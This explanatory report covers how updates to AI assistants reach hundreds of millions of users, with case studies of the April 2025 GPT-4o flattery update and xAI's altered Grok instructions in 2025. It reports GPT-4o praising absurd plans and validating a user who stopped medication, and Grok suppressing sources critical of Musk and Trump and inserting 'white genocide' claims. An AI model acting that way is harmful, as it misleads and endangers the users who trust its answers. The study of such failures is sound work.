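# Simultaneous model updates reaching hundreds of millions of users at once

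## How one change to an AI assistant reaches all its users

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known include ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, Claude from Anthropic and Grok from xAI. Each relies on a large language model, a program that produces text using a vast set of numbers, called weights, which its maker sets by training. The provider runs many identical copies of the model in data centres. The app on a user's phone mainly passes messages to one of these copies and shows the replies.

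People who use the same app on the same plan therefore usually get answers from the same model with the same standing instructions. When the provider swaps the model or edits the instructions, they all get the changed assistant, often within a day or two, without having to install anything. Bad versions of older desktop software spread slowly because many people put off updating, an option that users of an AI assistant rarely have.

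Most of these changes are improvements or are too small for anyone to comment on, but some go wrong. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. An update could also introduce a slant, a systematic tilt in an assistant's answers towards one side, interest or view, whether or not anyone intended it. How far a slant spreads depends a good deal on how soon somebody notices it.

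### How many people use the same assistant

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That August, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, put the figure at 700 million (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reported about the same number in December. An update to ChatGPT's default model now reaches more than twice as many people as it did in the spring of 2025.

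Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). This figure is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only occasionally.

These numbers are also less certain than they look. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) pointed to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academics. The study counted signed-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so one person with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop, could count twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of the number of distinct people.

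Users of an app do not all share one model, either. According to Rijo, free Gemini accounts have had only one model, Flash-Lite, since October 2026, while Google keeps its newer Gemini 4 Argon for paying subscribers. A fault in Argon would not affect free users.

A model can also reach people who have never opened its maker's app. Other companies build products on it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model and get text back. Google's models process nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute through APIs, more than four times as many as a year earlier.

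### The layers of a deployed assistant

Several pieces of software produce the answer a user sees, and the provider can change any of them after release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) separates changes to the model itself from changes to the system around it. The title refers to changes that affect how a deployed system behaves and that the provider does not publicly disclose.

The weights are the deepest layer. Providers change them mainly through post-training, which follows the initial training on large amounts of text and shapes the model's manner, values and helpfulness. New weights can change answers on any subject, including subjects the provider did not intend to affect. To save money, a provider may also store the same weights at lower numerical precision (quantization), which can change answers too.

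The system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider places before every conversation. It is ordinary text, and might tell the model to keep answers short or to be wary of a certain kind of source. An edit takes effect without retraining, but it does not change what the model learned in training, so it may suppress a habit without removing it.

Filters are rules or smaller models that check messages and replies and block some of them. A stricter filter can make an assistant refuse a subject that its main model would discuss. With search and retrieval, the assistant looks up web pages or documents, and the model writes its answer from them. If the provider drops a newspaper from the search results or ranks it lower, answers about current events may shift even though the model has not changed.

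Routing software decides which model handles a message. It might send an easy question to a cheap model and a hard one to an expensive model. A new routing rule can change the model for only some conversations. Outsiders have little chance of seeing this, as no provider that Abraham and Bucknall examined disclosed the route in its API responses.

A provider can change some layers faster than others. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its second account of the April update, is the source for the timings below for weights and the system prompt. Published timings for the other layers are hard to find, and the entries marked "probably" are inferences from how such software generally works.

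| Layer | What a change requires | Time to reach users | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | New post-training; GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year | Two days in April 2025 | About 24 hours, by returning to the earlier version |
| System prompt | An edit to a text | Overnight in April 2025 | Probably as fast as the edit |
| Filters | A new setting, or retraining of a small model | Probably hours for a setting | Probably hours |
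| Search and retrieval | New ranking rules or lists of sources | Probably hours; longer if engineers rebuild the index | Probably the same |
| Routing | A new rule | Probably minutes to hours | Probably the same |

Model weights take a long time to train, but switching from one set to another is quick. Returning to the previous version takes about a day because that version still exists, and much of the day is spent keeping the service stable while traffic moves over.

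### The usual path to release

A change to an AI assistant reaches users through a release pipeline, which is the people, permissions and software involved in taking it from an idea to the public app. OpenAI described its pipeline in some detail in a May 2025 post, which also announced changes to it. Other companies' pipelines may differ.

A change starts in post-training, when engineers take a model already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on a broad set of ideal answers, some written by people and some by existing models. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model produces answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Separate signals might measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. Another signal measures how well the answer follows the Model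 Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave.

The weight given to each signal matters as much as which signals are used. Giving more weight to user approval and less to correctness produces a different assistant from the same procedure. OpenAI's engineers also test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one candidate model, which can behave in ways that none of the separate tests showed.

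The candidate then goes through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions that test mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness without involving users. Experienced staff talk to the model too, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also runs safety tests. In early 2025, the ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while the company used tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. For its most capable models, OpenAI added checks for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and asked testers inside and outside the company to try to make the models misbehave.

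OpenAI next runs an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small number of users while the rest keep the current version. It compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between side-by-side answers, and their patterns of use. If the results look good, the company begins a staged rollout, releasing the change to a small share of users and widening the release if nothing goes wrong. If staff dislike the early signals, they can order a rollback, which returns all users to an earlier version.

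A political slant could get through most of these checks without anyone acting in bad faith. Offline tests find a slant only if they include questions that would expose it. An A/B test that measures approval may even favour a slanted model, since people tend to like answers that agree with them. A slant confined to one subject would affect few of the conversations in a small test group and hardly change the averages. A staged rollout helps only if the problem appears before the rollout is complete, and two days leaves little time for that.

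OpenAI describes this process for candidate models but sets out no comparable one for the system prompt. A prompt edit that goes live on the night someone decides on it cannot have had a long A/B test first. That speed is valuable in an emergency, but it also means that one of the fastest ways to alter an assistant may be one of the least tested.

### Snapshots, aliases and what stays the same

Developers who use a model through an API pick it by name. Some names refer to a snapshot, one fixed version of a model, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Others are aliases, stable names that the provider can point to different versions over time. The alias deepseek-chat, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has worked continuously since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall traced ten documented releases behind it over nineteen months. A developer who used that name throughout would have used a series of different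 models without changing any code. Google and Anthropic also offer aliases that they can point to new versions, and say so in their documentation.

People who use the chatbot apps are in much the same position as a developer who uses an alias. They see a product name, perhaps with a version number, but none of the seven providers with both an app and an API told app users which snapshot the app was running.

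A developer can avoid sudden changes by pinning a snapshot, which means requesting a specific version of the model by its exact name. A customer-service tool on a pinned version should keep the same weights on the day the public app changes. But the provider may still alter the filters around the model, and outsiders have no public way to confirm that they are getting the version they requested. Pinned versions are also withdrawn eventually, on dates that vary with the company running them. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service, which rents out models from several makers, listed it for another 143 days.

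Models offered under the same name can behave differently on two hosts, even on the same day. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. Some people who appear to use the changed model will therefore not get the change, or will get it in a different form.

A new version of ChatGPT does not change Claude or Gemini, so users can ask two assistants the same question as a rough check on both. The check is weaker if both already share the same slant.

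Users' settings also stay in place after an update. ChatGPT lets people write custom instructions, and it can use its memory of earlier conversations in new ones. If someone has asked for blunt criticism, that request remains saved, but the new model may follow it less closely than the old one did.

### Three intervals

The history of a faulty change includes three intervals that are easily confused. One is time to notice, which runs from when the change goes live until users or the provider recognise that behaviour has changed. Users may complain for days before the provider agrees, so the length of this interval depends on whose recognition counts. A staged rollout also makes the starting point unclear, since some people get the new version before others.

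Time to find the cause runs from that recognition until the provider knows which change was responsible. Finding the cause can be hard even with full access to the system. Several layers may have changed in the same week, and even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question, so a few odd replies are weak evidence about the cause.

Time to reverse is the time from the decision to act until users have the earlier behaviour back. A provider can reverse an update before it knows what caused the fault. In April 2025 OpenAI recognised the problem about two days after the rollout finished and completed the rollback around a day after starting it, yet on 2 May it was still working out what had gone wrong. Undoing a release is enough if the fault arrived with it, but if the fault built up over several releases, there may be no clean version to go back to, and the provider then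 has to understand the fault before it can remove it. A rollback also does nothing about the answers people have already read and perhaps acted on.

Every documented case is a change that somebody noticed. A slant that nobody has recognised appears in no list of incidents, however long it has lasted, so the known cases probably make detection look faster than it is.

### Measuring exposure

A simple product allows a rough comparison between faults of very different kinds:

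Exposure = users reached × share of their conversations touched × size of the shift × duration

The users reached by a change are the people who used the altered version while it was live. Their number is smaller than the publicized user total if the change affected only one plan or model. If the change was live for only a few days, it also missed monthly users who didn't open the app in that time.

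The share of conversations affected depends on the kind of fault. A change of tone can show in nearly every reply, whereas a slant on immigration matters only when immigration comes up. A new system prompt precedes every conversation, but it affects only those where it changes the answer.

The size of the shift can be measured in percentage points. If half of an assistant's answers on a disputed tax plan lean in favour of it, and 60% do after an update, the shift is ten percentage points. Its duration is how long users spend with the altered version, which includes the time it takes to notice the shift, any delay before the provider acts, and the time it takes to reverse the update. Searching for the cause adds to the duration only if the reversal has to wait for it.

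Some invented numbers show how the factors trade off. Suppose one fault affects half of all conversations, shifts answers by ten points and lasts four days. Its exposure per user is 0.5 × 10 × 4 = 20 point-days. A second fault affects only the 2% of conversations about one political subject, but grows steadily from zero to ten points over a year, averaging five. Its exposure per user is 0.02 × 5 × 365 = 36.5 point-days. Across 1.2 billion users, the totals are 24 billion and about 44 billion point-days. The second fault produces nearly twice as much exposure as the first, though very few people would encounter it on any given day.

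The product measures what an assistant showed people, not what they came to believe. It also treats four days at ten points as equal to forty days at one, though there is no particular reason to think persuasion works that way. The factors are also not independent. A large shift in many conversations tends to end sooner because users and staff have more chances to notice it, while a small shift in a few conversations may last as long as the provider keeps the model.

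## The GPT-4o flattery update of April 2025

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the assistant praise almost any idea users gave it. The change was large and affected a great many conversations, but it ended quickly. OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong, a short one on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, compared the second to the reports engineers write after a service outage.

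Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counted 451 days between GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 and its replacement as the default model in August 2025. GPT-4o changed several times in that period but kept the same name.

### From release to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday 25 April. OpenAI expected users to find the change subtle, and its release notes included little detail. The paragraph that BGR quoted opened with a promise of "additional improvements to GPT-4o". Sam Altman, the chief executive, was more specific on X, where he wrote that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality".

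Altman admitted the problem almost at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), a running story that began on 26 April, reports that he said the model still "glazes too much", slang for gushing praise, and promised a fix. The word "still" suggests that some of the flattery predated the update. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) dates his recognition of the problem to the Friday itself.

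Over the weekend, users posted many examples on Reddit and X. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reproduced one post from 27 April, about a joke dilemma between a kitchen appliance and the safety of five animals. In a thread on OpenAI's own forum, *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, a user listed complaints that had reached the top of Reddit within twelve hours, among them "Oh God Please Stop This". VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* quoted an X user whose sister, who had no technical background, had also complained that ChatGPT kept validating her and that she found it hard to trust.

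OpenAI's staff monitored usage and feedback over those two days, and by Sunday 27 April they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Altman posted that day that the last couple of updates had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". In AI, sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt as a stopgap. Willison obtained a leaked copy of the earlier prompt, which included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". Willison believes the edit removed that line, though OpenAI did not confirm it. On Monday the company began moving everyone back to the previous weights, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder reported that free users had the older version by Tuesday morning, and Altman said paying users would get it later that day.

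Outsiders therefore noticed within about a day of the full release, and OpenAI reached its own verdict about a day later.

### What users saw

In the most widely shared example, a Reddit user described a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick. GPT-4o recommended putting $30,000 into it and wrote, in a passage that Willison reproduced, "It's not just smart — it's genius."

Other replies were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." In an exchange shared on X, Josh Whiton used deliberately misspelled, ungrammatical English to ask the model for an IQ assessment, and it replied that Whiton came across as "unusually sharp".

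Several of these people were trying to provoke the model. VentureBeat (2025), for instance, described one user who pretended to have paranoid delusions. Staged examples are poor evidence of how often ordinary users met the problem, which neither of OpenAI's accounts quantifies, but they are better evidence of how easy it was to find. Anyone with a free account could ask a silly question and have a screenshot in a minute, and other people could see what was wrong without an explanation.

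### How training produced the flattery

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

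A made-up example shows how two harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose training scores each answer with a weighted average of two signals:

Score = (1 − w) × primary signal + w × user approval

A candid answer gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. With no weight on approval, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.6. One change raises w, the weight on approval, to 0.2, and the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. A second change, also worth 0.2, would give the same result if engineers tested it alone. Together, the two changes raise w to 0.4, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. This happens once w exceeds one third, and neither change raises it that far alone.

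Real training involves many more signals, and OpenAI has not published how it weights them. But the example fits what the company described, and it shows why testing components separately offers limited protection.

ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The system prompt, which told the model to match the user's vibe, probably contributed too, but it is unlikely to have been the whole cause. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and that the company had found an "antidote". But OpenAI replaced the weights the next day, which it would have had little reason to do if a new prompt had fixed the problem. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, also doubted that a prompt alone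 could undo it, and Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in a Reddit Q&A that prompts are too blunt for teaching a model to disagree gracefully.

### How the update passed every check

OpenAI put effort into its checks before release, but they still failed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to reconstruct how the company chose the update. Engineers built many versions, and a handful reached the A/B test. A version known internally as HH clearly won. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it the next day.

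The offline tests did not detect the sycophancy because none of the tests used to decide on a release measured it. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had built one in 2022, and OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

Only the least formal check, a "vibe check" by a team called Model Behavior, picked up a problem. A team member told the Times that HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI gave more weight to HH's good metrics than to these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

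The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a channel on Slack, the workplace chat service, to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true, since a worry that people discuss in a chat channel may never become a formal objection. If the employees are right, some people at OpenAI recognised the fault before the update reached the public, but the company's process failed to bring their concern to bear on the decision to release it.

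Georgetown Law points to a wider cause. OpenAI had lost many of its safety researchers over the previous year, and the Financial Times reported on 10 April that the company had cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. These changes may have affected how much weight a tester's objection carried, but they do not explain the lack of a release test for sycophancy, because OpenAI had no such test to cut.

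### Why approval is a poor alarm

People often like praise, so user approval made the model's flattery look like an improvement on OpenAI's dashboards. OpenAI also used thumbs ratings both as a reward in training and as a measure in the trial with real users, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings was likely to do well in the trial. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's second account, argues that training on thumbs ratings or trial results will push a model towards sycophancy "up to an absurd level".

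It is less clear why the public objected so strongly to a model that trial users had liked. OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback, which did not capture how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may enjoy compliments at first but find them irritating after many repetitions. Another likely reason is that trial users saw only their own conversations. After the release, a user whose novel ChatGPT had called brilliant could go online and see that it had said the same about excrement on a stick.

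It is also possible that most users never turned against the update. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* remarked that many users seemed to like it, and Jang said that some had appreciated the effusive, emoji-heavy style for brainstorming. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the outcry to OpenAI's "most vocal users". If the average rating stayed high throughout, the trial had predicted it correctly, and the problem was corrected because a loud minority made specific, checkable complaints.

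The same reasoning applies to a political slant, where opposing ratings can also cancel out. Suppose an update makes all of an assistant's answers about rent control favour one side of the dispute. Supporters of that side are a little happier with the answers and opponents a little less happy. If the two groups are about equal in size, the average rating may stay the same. People who know little about rent control may have no opinion on whether the answers are fair, so their ratings don't measure fairness. Separating the ratings by users' politics would reveal the split, but the company would first have to know or guess those politics, which raises other problems.

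### The version that came back

After the rollback, OpenAI described the restored model as having "more balanced behavior". This model, a late-March version known internally as GG, still had some of the flattery problem. Altman had complained about the last couple of updates, which included GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

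ChatGPT had shown signs of trouble before HH. Al-Sibai wrote in *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT's Personality Insufferable* that Altman's Sunday post followed "weeks of user complaints". In March, Altman and other executives had received a series of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

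GPT-4o remained the default for another 100 days after the rollback. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. The newspaper did not tie these cases to particular versions, and it would be wrong to attribute them all to HH, which was public for about four days. The milder version that replaced it drew less notice but lasted much longer. If total exposure is measured as excess flattery multiplied by days, a version in place for 100 days needs only one twenty-fifth of the excess flattery to match one in place for four.

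### OpenAI's promises and their record

OpenAI made about a dozen voluntary promises in its two posts. Outsiders can see whether it kept some of them, such as adding a new menu or publishing a release note, but others concern meetings and tests that only the company can see.

| Promise in April or May 2025 | Record |
|---|---|
| Let users choose among several personalities | Kept; by November 2025 the options included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly" |
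| Reduce sycophancy through training | Largely kept with GPT-5 in August 2025, which was less validating |
| Test for sycophancy before each release | OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding such tests; it had published no technical details by the end of July |
| Treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch | Not verifiable from outside |
| Announce even subtle changes and explain known limitations | Partly kept |
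| Give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction | Doubtful, given a growth target set in October 2025 |

Some of the evidence on GPT-5 comes from outside OpenAI. In October 2025 Common Sense Media, a child-safety organisation, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it could still miss harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. An MIT laboratory that had earlier worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 did markedly better in simulated crises. These tests covered mental health, so they are weaker evidence of whether GPT-5 will tell someone that their business plan is bad.

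OpenAI's record on announcements is mixed. In June 2025 it rolled back an update to o4-mini, a smaller model, after an automatic measure showed a rise in content flags, and it recorded the rollback in its release notes. On 2 September the company announced that it might send some sensitive conversations to a different model, whatever the user had selected. Late that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on X that the system could switch models in the middle of a chat. Wu describes this switching as one of the grievances of people who had deliberately chosen GPT-4o. An announcement on a company website is little help to users who see no notice in the conversation itself.

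The doubt about long-term satisfaction comes from an October 2025 internal memo in which Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily return was also one of the measures on which HH had won. OpenAI says that people return because the product is useful, and a company can pursue both growth and honesty.

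In a brief at the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes. It also asked how the company had told users that they had received replies which, in OpenAI's words, validated doubts or urged impulsive actions. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions contacting those users. Someone who had stopped taking medication with ChatGPT's encouragement would have had to learn about the fault from the news.

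### GPT-5 and the protests over retired models

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the old model from ChatGPT. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In that respect it finished the repair that the April rollback had begun, but many users hated the new model.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia et al., 2026) measured the reaction on the main Reddit forum for ChatGPT. In the week after GPT-5 launched, users wrote about 700 posts a day, compared with a three-year average of 125. About 27% of the week's posts complained about GPT-5, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations, and at least three in ten of these complaints involved emotional support or attachment. OpenAI estimated that such use made up only about 2% of ChatGPT messages. One comment collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reads, "Its removal feels like losing a companion."

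OpenAI quickly gave way. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that Altman announced paying users would get GPT-4o back, and on 14 October promised a new version of ChatGPT that could have a personality more like what people had liked about GPT-4o. Public complaints had helped remove a flattering model in April and helped bring one back in August. Complaints are good evidence that something has changed but much weaker evidence that the change was for the worse, so a company that reverses changes because users complain may undo a correction.

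OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Wu collected 61,846 posts from X by people who used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Four days after the removal, OpenAI also withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias that gave developers ChatGPT's current version of the model. The newest fixed snapshot OpenAI still offered dated from November 2024, before either GG or HH. Researchers can no longer run those versions to measure how sycophantic they were, so they have to rely on saved conversations and tests from the time.

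In November 2026, users again protested on X when OpenAI set 23 December as the retirement date for GPT-5.6 and made GPT-6.2 Sol the default, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026). In *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, Blake (2026) reported that fans called the replacement inferior and the change "painful". Users had about a month's warning, twice what GPT-4o users received in February.

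These protests don't show whether users can detect a model change on their own, because OpenAI had announced each replacement and given the new model a new name. Users who know that a model has changed will look for differences and may imagine some. OpenAI released HH under the old name, with a vague release note and one cheerful post from Altman, and people still noticed the change within a day.

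### How far the crudeness of the fault explains the speed

During the controversy, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A more skilful flatterer would praise the good parts of a plan and say nothing about the rest, and each answer would look reasonable by itself.

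Two versions of GPT-4o allow a rough comparison. HH flattered people in conversations on any subject and lasted about four days. GG flattered them less blatantly and stayed in use despite weeks of complaints. The comparison is imperfect because GG's milder flattery was easier to tolerate as well as harder to notice, and because OpenAI knew about it when it returned to GG and had other reasons for keeping that version.

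People took much longer to notice a slower change. Dai and colleagues gathered 137,154 posts from the Reddit forum, written between December 2022 and November 2025, and used software to sort them into recurring topics without choosing the topics in advance. Posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist, and about feeling attached to it, began to rise almost as soon as GPT-4o came out in May 2024. They judged that the model's behaviour was not widely discussed in public until the flattery scandal eleven months later.

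The researchers also built a monitor to see how much sooner someone could have known. It compares new posts on each topic with a historical baseline and raises an alert when the topic has grown by more than a set factor. Its statistical test caps the chance of a false alert at a chosen level however long the monitor runs, even with daily checks. When run over the old posts, it first raised an alert about emotional use in October 2024, about six months before the scandal but about five months after the rise began. The researchers ran it in hindsight, on a forum whose members are younger and more often male than the general public, and attachment to a chatbot differs from flattery by one. Even so, five months is slow for a monitor built to detect such trends, given that people were openly writing about this one.

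People probably caught the flattery in days rather than months mostly because it was crude, though other factors also helped expose HH. On the day the rollout finished, Altman told a large audience in a post that the personality had changed. The change was sudden, so regular users could compare Friday's assistant with Wednesday's. The flattery also appeared in casual chats, where people had no stake in believing it. By contrast, the goblin metaphors that began appearing in ChatGPT's answers in 2025 were odd enough to spot but gave few people a reason to complain.

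OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it still had the previous weights, and it could have reversed a subtler fault just as quickly once somebody had recognised it. Recognising a fault is harder. OpenAI's specialists had the best chance of doing so, because they knew the earlier versions well and were looking for changes in tone. Yet by the company's account, the most that some of them reported was that the model "felt" slightly off, even though this was one of the crudest faults in ChatGPT's history.

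## Grok's altered instructions in February, May and July 2025

The clearest public cases of sudden political slant come from Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In at least two of them, somebody deliberately wrote the slant into the system prompt, whereas OpenAI did not intend to make ChatGPT flatter its users. By xAI's account, none of the three Grok cases involved a change to the weights.

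Grok can be used privately, but since December 2024 it has also been part of X, Musk's social network. Anyone on X can tag @grok and get a reply that everyone in the thread can read. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) cites an analysis of 41,000 of these public exchanges, in which people mostly wanted information, a fact-check or help in a debate. A slanted reply could therefore reach people while they were trying to find out who was right.

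| 2025 | Change | Went live | Ended | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | An instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump | xAI gave no time | By Sunday 23 February | An employee acted without asking anyone |
| May | An instruction to give a particular response on South African politics | 14 May, about 3:15 AM Pacific time | Off-topic replies stopped within hours | An "unauthorized modification"; xAI named nobody |
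| July | Old instructions to be blunt and match the tone of posts | 7 July, about 11 PM Pacific time | After 16 hours | A code update revived them by accident |

### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

In late February, days after xAI released Grok 3, users turned on its "Think" setting, which displays the reasoning the model writes before its answer, and asked who spread the most misinformation. TechCrunch (2025) reported that this reasoning mentioned an explicit instruction not to name Musk or Trump. A user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the instruction, which VentureBeat quoted: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

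TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour once, but by Sunday morning Grok was mentioning Trump again. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed on X that Grok had been given the instruction. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" made the change without asking for confirmation, and that Musk was not involved.

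Outsiders could confirm that the instruction had existed and that xAI had removed it. Euronews (2025) found in early March that Grok again answered "Elon Musk" without hedging. Outsiders had no way to check who wrote the instruction or who knew about it. It is also unknown when the instruction took effect, though Grok 3 was so new that it could have affected the model's answers for about a week at most.

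Babuschkin said the episode showed the system "working as it should", because xAI lets users see its prompts. Users found the instruction, and xAI withdrew it. But by Babuschkin's own account, one employee had been able to change Grok's answers about the company's owner without anyone else's approval, and members of the public had to point this out.

### May: South Africa in unrelated replies

On 14 May, Grok's reply bot on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the unfounded claim that white farmers there are victims of an organised killing campaign. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) lists questions that prompted these replies, including one about HBO's name changes and another about a wrestling match. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), New York Times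 reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the pattern, and two news organisations then confirmed it.

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, showed Grok a photograph from a dog show and asked, "is this true?" Grok's reply was about attacks on white farmers. Golbeck told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that a chatbot's wording normally varies, but Grok kept making nearly identical points. Golbeck concluded that somebody had "hard-coded" the response and mistakenly made it appear too often.

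Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* (2025) recounts that the replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted. xAI said nothing to reporters for more than a day. Late on Thursday, it largely confirmed Golbeck's reading, saying that someone had changed the bot's prompt to make it "provide a specific response on a political topic" and had circumvented the company's review process to do so.

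xAI did not publish the text of the edit. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce what it presented as the instruction, and AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* (2025) reprinted it. This version told Grok to accept the claim as real and to reflect it "even if the query is unrelated". If the text is genuine, the off-topic replies were what the author had asked for, rather than a mistake as Golbeck supposed. But chatbots often invent such details, and Grok also told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim. In at least one reply, quoted by Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Grok added that South African courts had called the narrative "imagined", which is hardly accepting it as real.

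xAI also did not say who was responsible. Several news reports blamed an employee, but Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* (2025) pointed out that xAI's statement avoided the word "employee" where readers would expect it. Gizmodo suspected Musk. A day earlier, he had shared a post claiming that white crosses lining a street in South Africa stood for murdered white farmers, and Grok had told users that the crosses commemorated farmers of every race. Gizmodo admitted that it had no proof and that staff might have acted on their own to please Musk.

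The edit may also have affected Grok's answers after Wednesday. On Thursday, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, because the number came from "mainstream sources". The Decoder thought this might be a side effect of the same edit, since the text Tufekci obtained also included an instruction to doubt mainstream narratives. But the official prompt that xAI published that Thursday instructed Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority, so xAI's approved instructions could have contributed too. By 21 May, Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions about the Holocaust.

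### July: two changes in three days

The July incident is harder to untangle because xAI changed Grok's instructions twice in quick succession, once openly and once, it says, by accident.

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it described right-wing political violence as more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". That weekend, xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

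By Tuesday morning, users were complaining that Grok had tilted to the right. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, described one reply that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI to the public, attributed the shift to the new lines in Grok's instructions.

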